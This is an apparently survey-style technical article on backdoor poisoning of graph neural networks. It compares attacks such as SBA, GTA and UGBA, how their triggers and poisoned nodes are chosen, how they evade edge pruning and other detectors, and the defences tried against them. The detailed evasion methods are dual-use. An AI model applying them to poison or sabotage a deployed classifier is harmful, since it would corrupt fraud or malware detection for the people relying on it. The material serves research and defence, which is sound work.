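# Stealth versus attack success in backdoor poisoning of graph neural networks

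## How a backdoor enters a graph neural network, and what stealth means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network. It classifies nodes, or whole graphs, by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. Its uses include fraud detection, malware detection and healthcare. A backdoor attack corrupts part of the training data so that the trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker (the target class) whenever an input carries a particular pattern (the trigger). *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first such attack on GNNs, against models that classify whole graphs. Most later work is on models that classify single nodes.

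To avoid detection, the attacker wants to alter only a few nodes and make small, ordinary-looking changes. But a model learns a pattern only if it is frequent or distinctive enough to reduce the training loss, and such patterns are also the easiest to find.

### Graphs, labels and message passing

In a graph of a payment network, each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that have exchanged money. Each account also has numerical features, such as its age and monthly transfer volume. A graph whose nodes have features is called an attributed graph. Node classification here means labeling each account as legitimate or fraudulent.

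Labeling is laborious because someone has to investigate each account. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN), addresses the case where only a small subset of nodes has labels and the model infers the rest. Most backdoor research also assumes an inductive setting, in which the nodes to classify later are absent from the training graph. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social network that has to classify newly enrolled users. An attacker in this setting cannot tailor the trigger to known test nodes.

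GNNs work by message passing. In each layer the model combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. One common version takes a plain average:

h′(v) = σ( W · average of h(v) and of h(u) for every neighbour u )

Here h(v) is node v's current list of numbers, which starts as its features, and h′(v) is the updated list. W is the matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is the non-linear function. After two layers, an account's numbers reflect accounts two steps away, and a final step converts them into a probability for each label. The output for an account therefore depends partly on accounts that other people control, so a fraudster who cannot edit a stranger's account can still influence its output by sending it money.

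### The attack in order

The attacker first picks some nodes in the training graph to poison. The poisoning budget is the maximum number of nodes the attacker may poison. The attacker then attaches a trigger to each poisoned node. A trigger is usually a few new nodes linked to one another and to the poisoned node, and the trigger size is the number of nodes in one trigger. Some attacks instead change the features of existing nodes (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *DShield*).

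In a dirty-label attack, the attacker assigns the poisoned nodes to the target class regardless of their true class, so fraudulent accounts with the trigger are labeled legitimate. Dai and colleagues consider this realistic where labels come from user reports. A clean-label attack poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct.

The victim then trains a GNN on the poisoned graph as usual. Because every node with the trigger carries the same label, the model learns to predict that label from the trigger. Later the attacker attaches a trigger to a new node and, if the attack has worked, the model assigns that node to the target class.

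The first attack used random patterns as triggers. Newer attacks compute them, and this leads to an optimisation on two levels, since the quality of a trigger depends on a model that does not exist until somebody has trained it on that trigger. In general form, after Dai and colleagues:

At the outer level, the attacker chooses P and g to minimise Σ ℓ( f(v + g(v); θ′), t ) + β · C(g), where the sum runs over the nodes v in U.

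At the inner level, θ′ is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ( f(v; θ), y(v) ) over the nodes in L plus Σ ℓ( f(v + g(v); θ), t ) over the nodes in P.

Limits: |P| ≤ Δ and |g(v)| ≤ s.

The GNN is f, with parameters θ. L is the set of labelled nodes, and y(v) is the label of node v. P is the set of poisoned nodes, t is the target class, and g is a generator that produces a trigger g(v) for node v; v + g(v) is the node with its trigger attached. The loss ℓ is large when a prediction differs from the specified label. The inner level is ordinary training on poisoned data, which produces θ′. The outer level measures how well the trigger works on U, a broad set of nodes that stands in for the test nodes the attacker cannot see. C(g) penalizes conspicuous triggers and β is the weight of that penalty, so a higher β makes the trigger less visible but possibly weaker. Δ is the poisoning budget, and s is the maximum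 trigger size.

Attackers solve this only approximately. They don't have the victim's model, so they train a surrogate model, which *HeteroHBA* (2025) describes as simulating the victim's response to the poisoned data. They usually alternate between training the surrogate for a few steps and improving the generator for one step. How well the result transfers to the victim's model depends on how closely the surrogate resembles it.

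### What attacker and defender know

The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) classifies attackers and defenders by their level of access. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and training process, a black-box attacker can only query the model and see part of the training data, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Attacks on node classification typically assume that the attacker can read the training graph but does not know the victim's architecture or parameters.

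Papers differ in what they allow the attacker to do, and a given success rate is more impressive when the attacker is more restricted. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, let the attacker see only part of the training data and forbid changes to labels or to existing nodes and edges. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, limit the attacker at test time to things an ordinary user can do, such as opening accounts, editing a profile and making connections. In their cryptocurrency example, a fraudster links their account to a trigger account by using the same smart contract, and the backdoored model then classifies the fraudster's account as legitimate.

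The defender has the whole poisoned graph and can run any analysis on it, but does not know which nodes the attacker poisoned or which class is the target. Yu and colleagues also assume that the defender has no verified clean nodes for comparison, because such a set is costly to build. The hardest attack to defend against is an adaptive one, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

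### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test nodes with the trigger that are classified as the target class. Clean accuracy is the percentage of test nodes without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. *BadImplant* (2026) also reports the clean accuracy drop, which is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data minus that of the backdoored model.

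An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhang, Jia and colleagues excluded test graphs that belonged to the target class, since a correct prediction on those would count as a success. Even so, an unattacked model put 40% of the remaining Bitcoin graphs and 19% of the remaining Twitter graphs in the target class without any trigger. The full attack reached an ASR of 78% on Bitcoin and 82% on Twitter, so ordinary error accounted for about half of the Bitcoin figure.

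A trigger can also sway a model that has no backdoor, and cleaning the training data cannot prevent this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, removed every trigger from the training data of Cora, a citation network with seven classes, and attached triggers only at test time. The triggers resembled typical neighbours of target-class nodes, and ASR was 34.72%, against 14.29% for random guessing.

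Attaching triggers to many test nodes at once also distorts the measured attack success rate (ASR), because neighbouring triggers influence one another's nodes. Chen and colleagues varied the share of triggered test nodes from single nodes up to 100% and found that ASR rose in some cases and fell in others, so they now trigger one node at a time. Their evidence comes from heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node and edge.

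### Five kinds of stealth

Papers in this field use "stealthy" for at least five properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

The easiest form of stealth to measure is a small number of poisoned nodes. Poisoning fewer nodes usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR). On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, Dai and colleagues found that the ASR of GTA, an early attack with learned triggers, rose from 37.4% with 80 poisoned nodes to 94.8% with 2,400. A larger budget also reduces clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues averaged several attacks over three ordinary graphs and found that raising the budget from 1% to 10% of nodes and edges increased ASR from 66.08% to 92.73% but reduced clean accuracy from 71.03% to 68.84%.

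Keeping triggers small is different from poisoning few nodes, because an attacker can poison few nodes and still attach a large, dense cluster to each. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that success rose with the size and density of the trigger, but warned that a defender could search for a large cluster in which every node connects to every other.

A small trigger can still look odd. When Dai and colleagues deleted the 10% of edges whose endpoints had the least similar features, the attack success rate of GTA fell from 94.8% to 1.4%. Making a trigger resemble ordinary data protects it against such a filter but can make it harder to learn. In the 2021 experiments, purely random triggers succeeded more often than triggers built to look like natural networks. Whether a trigger looks ordinary also depends on the detector. *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026) judges stealth by how well its attack survives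 three defences, so its results don't show how the attack would perform against others.

Keeping the labels of poisoned nodes correct is another form of stealth, since a reviewer who checks those nodes finds nothing wrong with them. However, it greatly reduces attack success. Zhang, Ma and Dai adapted three dirty-label attacks to poison only correctly labelled nodes of the Pubmed citation network. With 100 poisoned nodes, the attacks had success rates of 38.4%, 71.1% and 64.2%, and tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed each rate by no more than half a percentage point. The model can already predict the label from the node's genuine features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

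Finally, a stealthy attack leaves clean accuracy unchanged. A noticeably worse model may never be deployed, and a defender with clean validation data can spot the loss. Researchers measure the drop by comparing the backdoored model with a second model trained on clean data. A real defender doesn't have that second model, so a drop of two or three points that is obvious in a results table may go unnoticed in practice.

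### Dilution by ordinary neighbours

Simple arithmetic explains much of the conflict between stealth and attack success. Suppose a layer averages a node, its d neighbours and one attached trigger node. The trigger's share of the average is 1/(d+2), which is a quarter for a node with two neighbours and 1/22 for a node with twenty. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) describes this form of averaging for GraphSAGE, a common GNN design.

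Let m be the average of a feature over the node and its d ordinary neighbours, and let x be the trigger node's value for that feature. Attaching the trigger changes the average by (x − m)/(d+2), so to raise it by 0.1, x must exceed m by 0.1 × (d+2). The table also gives the trigger's share after a second layer. That calculation assumes the trigger node is linked only to the node under attack, and it leaves out learned weights and non-linearity.

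| Neighbours d | Share, one layer | Share, two layers | Excess needed to shift the average by 0.1 | Directly attached trigger nodes needed for a quarter share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4 (about the Cora average) | 17% | 11% | 0.6 | 2 |
| 14 (about the OGB-arxiv average) | 6% | 4% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 2.2 | 7 |

If features run from 0 to 1, the last two rows are out of reach for a single trigger node.

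By the same sum, the trigger in a simple linear model adds (w · x)/(d+2) to the score of the target class, where x is now the trigger node's whole list of features and w is the weight the model gives each feature. This leaves the attacker four options, each of which gives up some kind of stealth. The attacker can enlarge x, which makes the trigger's features unusual. They can target a poorly connected node, which keeps d small, and a fraudster's own new account may well be one. They can increase w in the direction of the trigger, but this requires repeated exposure in training and so more poisoned nodes. They can also add trigger nodes, which raises the trigger's share but makes the trigger larger.

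The trigger's exact share depends on the model. The original GraphSAGE, in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), keeps a node's own numbers separate from the combined numbers of its neighbours, so with averaging, only the d neighbours dilute the trigger's share. A GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links of their own, which increases the influence of a sparsely connected trigger node.

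Zhang, Ma and Dai derive an upper bound on the probability that a triggered node lands in the target class:

probability ≤ 2m · exp( −k(1−γ)²D² / (2mS²) )

In this formula, m is the number of features, k is the node's number of neighbours, γ is the trigger's share of the neighbourhood, D is the distance between the average features of the node's own class and those of the target class, and S is the largest feature value. The bound rises with the trigger's share and falls as the number of neighbours grows. It is loose, so it supports little more than the direction of the effect. Pubmed, for example, has 500 features, which makes the factor in front 1,000, so the bound excludes nothing until the exponential drops below a thousandth.

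Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that their attack generally worked better when they made the Twitter graphs sparser. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) base a defence on the principle that a trigger must outweigh the evidence from ordinary neighbours, and they offer a proof that such influence must leave some visible sign.

### The usual test

Most node-level results come from one protocol. Dai and colleagues hide 20% of the nodes before the attack. They later add triggers to half of these to measure the attack success rate, and leave the other half clean to measure clean accuracy. The remaining 80% form the training graph, in which a tenth of the nodes have labels and another tenth are used for validation. Triggers have at most three nodes. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN, and the attack is then tested on three different architectures, with five runs on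 each.

On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, this leaves about 270 triggered test nodes, so one percentage point of ASR is fewer than three nodes. The budget for Cora is 10 poisoned nodes, which is 0.4% of the graph but roughly 4% of the labelled nodes. Papers differ in which of these percentages they call the poisoning rate.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues kept the same split but poisoned 565 nodes of OGB-arxiv, compared with 160 for Dai and colleagues. Zhang, Ma and Dai hid 50% of the nodes instead of 20%. Comparing success rates across papers requires checking such settings first.

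### "Few-shot" and "overfitting"

In a few-shot setting, very few usable examples are available, but the term may refer to any of three shortages. The attacker may be limited to a few poisoned nodes. The victim may have few labelled training nodes, which weakens its model before any attack. *Shoestring* (2019), a study of learning from one label per class, notes that performance degrades very quickly when labels are this scarce. Finally, the defender may have few clean samples to check a suspect model against.

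A model may overfit poisoned samples, fitting them unusually fast or closely, for two reasons. It may have learned the trigger as a shortcut to the target class, in which case the trigger also works on new nodes and ASR is high. Or it may have memorised each poisoned node by its own features, in which case the trigger does little on other nodes. Training loss is equally low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Some defences against poisoned images look for samples whose loss falls suspiciously fast, but Yu and colleagues doubt that this sign carries over to graphs, where edges connect poisoned and normal nodes.

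## 2020 to 2022: the first attacks, with fixed and then generated triggers

Two groups developed backdoor attacks on GNNs at about the same time in 2020. Zhang and colleagues inserted one fixed trigger into every graph they poisoned. Xi, Pang and colleagues trained a second network to design a different trigger for each graph (*Graph Backdoor*, 2020).

### A fixed random subgraph

The first of these attacks, which later papers call SBA (subgraph backdoor attack), targets models that label a whole graph, such as a model that labels the network of accounts around a Twitter user as fake or genuine. The attacker generates a small random graph as the trigger, joining each pair of its nodes with a set probability (0.8 by default). To insert a trigger of t nodes, the attacker picks t nodes at random in a training graph and rewires the connections among them to match the trigger. The attacker then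 gives the graph the target label, and rewires test graphs in the same way. Unlike most later attacks, SBA adds no nodes.

By default, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs and made the trigger a fifth the size of an average graph. COLLAB, in the table below, is a set of physicists' collaboration networks.

| Dataset | Poisoned training graphs | Trigger size | ASR | Same trigger, clean model | Clean accuracy, before and after |
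|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | about 22 of 438 | 3 | 78% | 51% | 73%, 70% |
| Twitter | about 49 of 987 | 13 | 82% | 24% | 71%, 69% |
| COLLAB | about 166 of 3,321 | 15 | 75% | 52% | 78%, 75% |

The fifth column gives the share of triggered test graphs that a model with no backdoor put in the target class. The poisoning itself therefore raised ASR by only 27 percentage points on Bitcoin and 23 on COLLAB, compared with 58 on Twitter. Enlarging the Twitter trigger to 30% of the average graph raised ASR to 90% and lowered accuracy by three points.

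The attack did not need the same trigger each time. When the researchers drew a new random trigger of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, ASR was 81%, against 82% with the fixed one. They suspect that the random triggers were similar enough in structure for the model to treat them alike. A defender who searches the training data for one repeated subgraph could therefore miss the attack. The attack worked better, however, when the trigger's density differed from that of the clean graphs. In a test with triggers of density 0.3, success dipped when the clean graphs had the same average density.

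### Randomised smoothing as an early defence

Zhang and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing as a defence against their own attack. It replaces a single prediction with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input. In their version, the defender makes 100 copies of a test graph. Each copy keeps the connection status of a random 10% of node pairs and drops all other edges. The model labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A small trigger will be missing from most copies, so it cannot change the vote.

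This reasoning yields a guarantee. If r is the share of pairs kept and T is the trigger size, the trigger can alter at most T(T−1)/2 pairs. The vote provably stays the same if, approximately,

(1 − r)^(T(T−1)/2) > 1.5 − p

The left side is the chance that a copy contains none of the altered pairs, and p is a cautious estimate of how often the model gives the winning label. Even if all 100 copies agree, p is only about 0.93 at the chosen 99.9% confidence level, so the right side is 0.57. With r at 0.1, the left side is 0.73 for a three-node trigger and 0.53 for a four-node trigger. The guarantee therefore covers triggers of at most three nodes, whatever the size of the graph. The default Twitter trigger had thirteen nodes.

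The defence sometimes worked well beyond its guarantee. Against the thirteen-node trigger, it cut ASR by 39 points and lowered accuracy by two points, but against the trigger 30% the size of the average graph, it cut ASR by less than one point. Keeping fewer pairs weakens the trigger further but also removes genuine information. The defender must also train the model on thinned graphs, since a smoothed model trained on ordinary Twitter graphs was only 48% accurate. Smoothing only protects predictions and doesn't identify the poisoned training graphs.

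### A trigger for each sample

GTA (graph trojaning attack), by Xi and colleagues, assumes a different threat, in which the attacker publishes a pre-trained GNN that already contains the backdoor. A user downloads it, adds a classifier and fine-tunes the whole system on their own data. The attacker has a small sample, typically 1%, of the data from the user's task, but doesn't know which classifier the user will add. GTA therefore targets the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the GNN passes to the classifier.

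To build a trigger, the attacker selects a small subgraph of the input. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, encodes every node of that subgraph together with its surroundings. The generator then turns these encodings into new features and joins two nodes if their transformed encodings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The resulting trigger replaces the selected subgraph. For whole-graph tasks, the attacker also searches for the part of the graph that needs the fewest edge changes to match the trigger. The attacker repeats the trigger generation and the search because each depends on the other.

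Training alternates between the model and the generator, using two losses:

- Retention loss: the average distance between the altered model's embedding of a graph and the original model's embedding of it.
- Attack loss: the average distance between the embeddings of triggered graphs from other classes and those of genuine target-class graphs.

The attacker holds the generator fixed and updates the model to reduce the retention loss, then simulates one more step of model training and updates the generator to reduce the attack loss. This avoids retraining the model after every change to the trigger, although the attacker still trains it fully about every 20 rounds to correct accumulated error. The victim downloads this model in the original attack, but it is only a surrogate in a pure poisoning attack.

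Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler versions of itself, not with SBA. Both versions used one trigger for all inputs. The first fixed the trigger as a complete subgraph, in which every node connects to every other, and learned one set of features shared by all its nodes. The second learned the trigger's connections and each node's features. The first three rows below are whole-graph tasks and the last two are node tasks.

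| Task | ASR, complete subgraph | ASR, learned fixed trigger | ASR, GTA | Clean accuracy lost, same order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 1.8, 1.2, 0.0 |
| AIDS compounds | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 1.7, 1.3, 1.4 |
| Toxic compounds | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 0.6, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Bitcoin transactions | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 0.9, 1.2, 0.9 |
| Facebook pages | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 4.0, 2.9, 2.4 |

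On Bitcoin, learning a better fixed trigger added 16.5 points of ASR, and fitting the trigger to each location added another 21.1. On Facebook, fitting it to each location added only 9.5 points, perhaps because Facebook's features are all zeros and ones, which limits how much the generator can adjust them. In the whole-graph tasks, smaller triggers also reduced GTA's attack success less than that of the fixed-trigger attacks, so tailoring the trigger reduced the need for a large one.

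The node results are not comparable with those of later papers because Xi and colleagues replaced 100 existing subgraphs and counted success over every unlabelled node close enough for the trigger to influence. Enlarging the trigger from 3 to 15 nodes first raised ASR and then slightly lowered it, probably because the number of nodes it had to affect grew faster than its influence. Making more model updates per generator update reduced the damage to clean accuracy but also lowered ASR.

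A generated graph may not correspond to anything that can exist, so the researchers also tested GTA on real Android apps. They allowed only changes that left an app working, such as adding calls that do nothing. ASR was 96.2%, compared with 100% without these restrictions, and the altered apps ran normally. The researchers conceded that someone who decompiled an app might find the useless calls and remove them.

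### Where to put the trigger

SBA chose nodes at random, and several researchers expected a deliberate choice to work better. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, put the trigger on the most central nodes, reasoning that these pass information to the most others. Their score is

score = λ · degree centrality + (1 − λ) · closeness centrality

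Degree centrality is a node's number of neighbours. Closeness centrality is higher the closer a node is to all the others. The researchers rescaled both to the same range and used λ to set the balance between them. They poisoned 5% of the training graphs with four-node triggers, replacing both the features and the connections of the chosen nodes.

On the DD dataset, the highest-scoring nodes gave an ASR of 97.1%, random nodes 94.2% and the lowest-scoring nodes 88.4%. These percentages match 67, 65 and 61 successes out of 69 test graphs, so the highest-scoring nodes beat random choice by only two graphs. Zhang and colleagues had found random nodes more effective on Twitter, with an ASR of 82%, compared with 68% for the best-connected nodes and 28% for nodes that already formed a dense cluster. On their other two datasets, the choice made little difference. These results therefore show no general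 advantage for central placement.

In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) chose where to place the trigger using explanation methods, which estimate which parts of an input most influenced a prediction. For whole graphs, they ranked nodes with GNNExplainer, then rewired the most important nodes, the least important or a random set. On a dataset of molecules, the ASR with GIN, a GNN that sums the features of neighbouring nodes, was 93.7% for the most important nodes, 97.7% for the least important and 98.2% for random ones. With GraphSAGE, the rates were 73.6%, 82.2% and 79.7%, in the same order.

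For single nodes, Xu and colleagues ranked features with a similar tool, GraphLIME. They poisoned 15% of the labelled nodes and set a tenth of each one's features to 1. On Cora, the attack success rate was 86.0% with random features, 84.1% with the most important and 84.2% with the least important. The least important features worked about as well as random ones, and Xu and colleagues recommended them as harder to detect, but they ran no detector. A Cora node has 1,433 features, each recording whether a word appears in a paper, so this trigger sets 143 of them to 1, which a simple word count might have exposed.

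Xu, Abad and Picek (2023), in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, revisited the question with a smaller trigger of 5% of the features and 10% of the labelled nodes poisoned. This time, placing the trigger in the least important features worked better than placing it in the most important ones in all four combinations of model and dataset. The gap was one to two points in three of them, but larger with a GCN on Cora (98.7% against 90.1%). In that case, the nodes that resisted the attack all kept their original class, and the researchers concluded that the model was still recognising the feature pattern of that class as well as the trigger. The study compared ASR and clean accuracy but again did not test detection. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still selects trigger nodes at random.

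### What counted as stealth

Most of these researchers considered an attack stealthy if the model stayed accurate on clean data, and the standard was loose. Sheng and colleagues presented an accuracy loss of up to seven points as acceptable. They also generated trigger features in two ways, one following the usual distribution in the data and one reversing it so that rare features became common. They made the reversed features the default because these succeeded more often, but did not test whether they made the trigger easier to find. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) reduced the trigger to a single node, which activates the backdoor when the attacker connects it to a target, but still named preserving accuracy as part of the main challenge.

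Xi and colleagues went further and measured how much a trigger changed the average number of connections per node and other statistics of the whole graph. The changes were tiny, but the malware graphs had 606 nodes on average and the trigger had three, so an average over the whole graph would barely change even if those three nodes were very unusual.

They also adapted Neural Cleanse, a defence designed for image models. It searches for the smallest change that moves inputs from other classes into a given class, and an unusually small change suggests a backdoor. In a test on molecules, the target class still looked suspicious in both fixed-trigger models, but the GTA model looked clean. This is probably because GTA generates a different trigger for each graph, so there is no single small change to find. The test covered only one task with two classes, and the method inspects a trained model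 rather than its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a dense-subgraph detector could find the triggers in poisoned graphs when given the exact trigger size. It found the trigger in 13% of Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter graphs and 2% of COLLAB graphs. Deleting the edges of the subgraphs it found left ASR above 70% on all three datasets and reduced accuracy to between 53% and 59%. This is good evidence against one simple detector, but it ignored node features and labels. The labels changed by the attack were an obvious trace, and Xu and Picek soon tried a version that left labels correct.

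Defences were also slow to appear. The survey by Yang and colleagues lists only three, one of them from before 2024. *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) uses trusted clean graphs to set a threshold for an explanation-based score, then prunes any test graph whose score exceeds it. Like smoothing, it acts on incoming graphs and leaves the poisoned training data in place. Researchers rarely examined the number of poisoned nodes until 2023, when Dai and colleagues found that SBA succeeded less than 0.1% of the time with 80 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv.

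## 2023: poisoning fewer nodes

SBA and GTA attach their triggers to nodes chosen at random. Dai and colleagues suspected that this wastes much of the budget. In 2023 they measured how many poisoned nodes the two attacks need on a large graph, then proposed UGBA (unnoticeable graph backdoor attack), which needs fewer.

### How success grows with the number of poisoned nodes

The measurements come from OGB-arxiv, with three-node triggers and a GraphSAGE model as the victim. Dai and colleagues tested two versions of SBA. Both connect the trigger nodes at random, but SBA-Samp copies their features from randomly chosen real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the real features.

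| Poisoned nodes | Share of all nodes | ASR, SBA-Samp | ASR, SBA-Gen | ASR, GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 0.14% | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 0.24% | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 0.47% | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 1.42% | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

GTA shows steadily diminishing returns from poisoning more nodes. Going from 80 to 240 nodes added 25 points of ASR, about 0.16 per node, while going from 800 to 2,400 added 12, less than 0.01 per node. SBA-Samp has more of a threshold, since it achieved almost nothing with 240 nodes and improved fastest between 240 and 800.

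The training loss probably explains both shapes. It is a sum with one term for each labelled node, and Dai and colleagues usually label a tenth of the nodes. With 80 poisoned nodes, only about one term in 200 trains the model to respond to the trigger. A random trigger has no link to the target class at first, and with too few examples the model never learns one. GTA's attacker trains the trigger against a surrogate model beforehand, so it is likely to push the victim's predictions towards the target class after only a few examples. Further poisoned nodes then mostly repeat what the model has already learned. Dai and colleagues add that random selection may pick many similar nodes from the same part of the graph.

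The number of nodes required depends heavily on the trigger. An ASR of about a third took 80 nodes with GTA, 400 with SBA-Gen and 800 with SBA-Samp, whose features came from real nodes. The number also depends on the victim model. In a separate test with 160 poisoned nodes, GTA succeeded 55.5% of the time against GraphSAGE, 75.2% against a GCN and 94.3% against a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The figures in the table are for GraphSAGE, the most resistant of the three.

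### Deleting dissimilar edges

Many real graphs show homophily, meaning that connected nodes tend to have similar features or labels. Earlier attacks ignored this, so their triggers often created edges between very different nodes. Dai and colleagues' pruning defence targets such edges by deleting the 10% of edges whose nodes' features have the lowest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

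A poisoned node keeps its false label after pruning and can still mislead the model. The researchers therefore also tested label discarding, which removes the labels of all nodes that lost an edge. The results below are for 2,400 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv.

| Defence | ASR, SBA-Samp | ASR, SBA-Gen | ASR, GTA | Clean accuracy, unattacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 65.5% |
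| Pruning | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning and label discarding | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% | 62.6% |

Pruning weakened GTA, the strongest attack, the most. GTA's training does not discourage unusual features, so its generator produces whichever features change the prediction most. SBA-Gen's triggers are weaker but follow the overall distribution of features, and more of them survived pruning.

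Dai and colleagues describe pruning's effect on accuracy as negligible, and on poisoned graphs the loss was only about one point. But on the unattacked graph it was 3.3 points, and a defender who doesn't know whether a graph is poisoned has to risk the larger loss. The loss was similar on Cora and on Flickr, a network of images linked by shared properties, but there was none on Pubmed.

The SBA results call for some caution because both versions scored about 15 points lower here than in the earlier test, with the same 2,400 nodes and supposedly the same settings.

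### How UGBA chooses nodes

UGBA's attacker first trains a GCN on the labelled nodes. The GCN gives each node a representation, a list of numbers that reflects the node's features and surroundings. For every class except the target class, the attacker takes the unlabelled nodes that the GCN assigns to that class and uses k-means to divide them into a chosen number of clusters based on their representations.

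The attacker then poisons the same number of nodes in each cluster, so that the budget covers many kinds of node. Dai and colleagues reason that if typical nodes with a trigger end up in the target class, other nodes like them probably will too. The number per cluster is

n = Δ / ((C − 1)K)

where Δ is the poisoning budget, C is the number of classes and K is the number of clusters in each class. OGB-arxiv has 40 classes, so a budget of 160 allows about four nodes per class. On Cora, a budget of 10 has to cover six classes, which leaves fewer than two nodes for each and little room for clustering within a class.

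The most typical nodes may also have many neighbours. A false label on such a node affects all of them and can noticeably lower clean accuracy. UGBA therefore scores each node as

score(v) = ‖h(v) − c‖ + λ · degree(v)

The first term is the distance between the node's representation h(v) and the centre c of its cluster. The degree is the node's number of neighbours, and λ sets its weight.

A low score means a typical node with few neighbours, which is the kind the attacker should choose by the paper's own reasoning. Yet the paper twice tells the attacker to take the nodes with the highest scores. If λ is 0.01, a node at distance 0.2 with three neighbours scores 0.23 and a node at distance 1.5 with 40 neighbours scores 1.9, so the written rule would select the unusual, well-connected node. This may be a slip in the text, but it matters to anyone who reimplements the attack from the paper.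 *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reused the score for a different threat, in which a provider compresses large graphs into small synthetic ones for training and plants a backdoor in the graphs it supplies. That paper repeated both the reasoning and the instruction to take the highest scores.

Some later attacks choose less typical nodes. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) selects nodes whose class the surrogate model predicts with low confidence, because these are easier to redirect. It also spreads them across classes so that the poisoned set doesn't look concentrated. *Krait* (2024) attacks graph prompt tuning, which adapts a pre-trained GNN to a new task by training a small added component. It criticises earlier attacks for poisoning as much as 10% of the data, and selects nodes with low homophily, optionally keeping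 only those with few neighbours. Another approach selects nodes by counting forgetting events, in which the model misclassifies a node it had classified correctly earlier in training.

### Making the trigger resemble its neighbour

UGBA's generator is a small neural network that takes the features of the node under attack and outputs the trigger's features and connections. To keep the trigger's edges from standing out, its training adds a penalty:

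penalty = Σ max( 0, T − similarity(u, w) )

The sum covers the edges (u, w) inside the trigger and the edge that attaches the trigger to the node. T is the lowest cosine similarity that goes unpenalised. Raising an edge's similarity above T brings no further benefit, so training can then concentrate on attack success.

Like other attacks with learned triggers, UGBA alternates between training the surrogate and improving the generator. It takes five surrogate steps for each generator step. UGBA's additions require little computation. Training took 41.8 seconds on OGB-arxiv, compared with 37.7 for GTA.

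Whether the penalty protects the trigger depends on the defender's pruning cut-off. Deleting 10% of edges meant a cut-off of about 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues set T to 0.5 on the first three graphs and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, so T was above the cut-off on those three and about equal to it on OGB-arxiv. When they varied T, the attack survived only above about 0.2 on Pubmed and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, roughly the cut-offs for those graphs.

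UGBA thus passed a test that measures the same property its training controls. A defender could raise the similarity cut-off, but this would delete more genuine edges. Cosine similarity also ignores the magnitude of the feature vectors, and later outlier detectors caught UGBA's triggers.

### Results with small budgets

Dai and colleagues compared the attacks on four graphs under their usual protocol. Each ASR below is an average over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT victim models.

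| Graph | Poisoned nodes | GTA, no defence | UGBA, no defence | GTA, pruning | UGBA, pruning | UGBA, pruning and label discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.3% | 97.0% | 17.6% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 86.6% | 92.3% | 28.1% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Flickr | 80 | 88.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0% | 96.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

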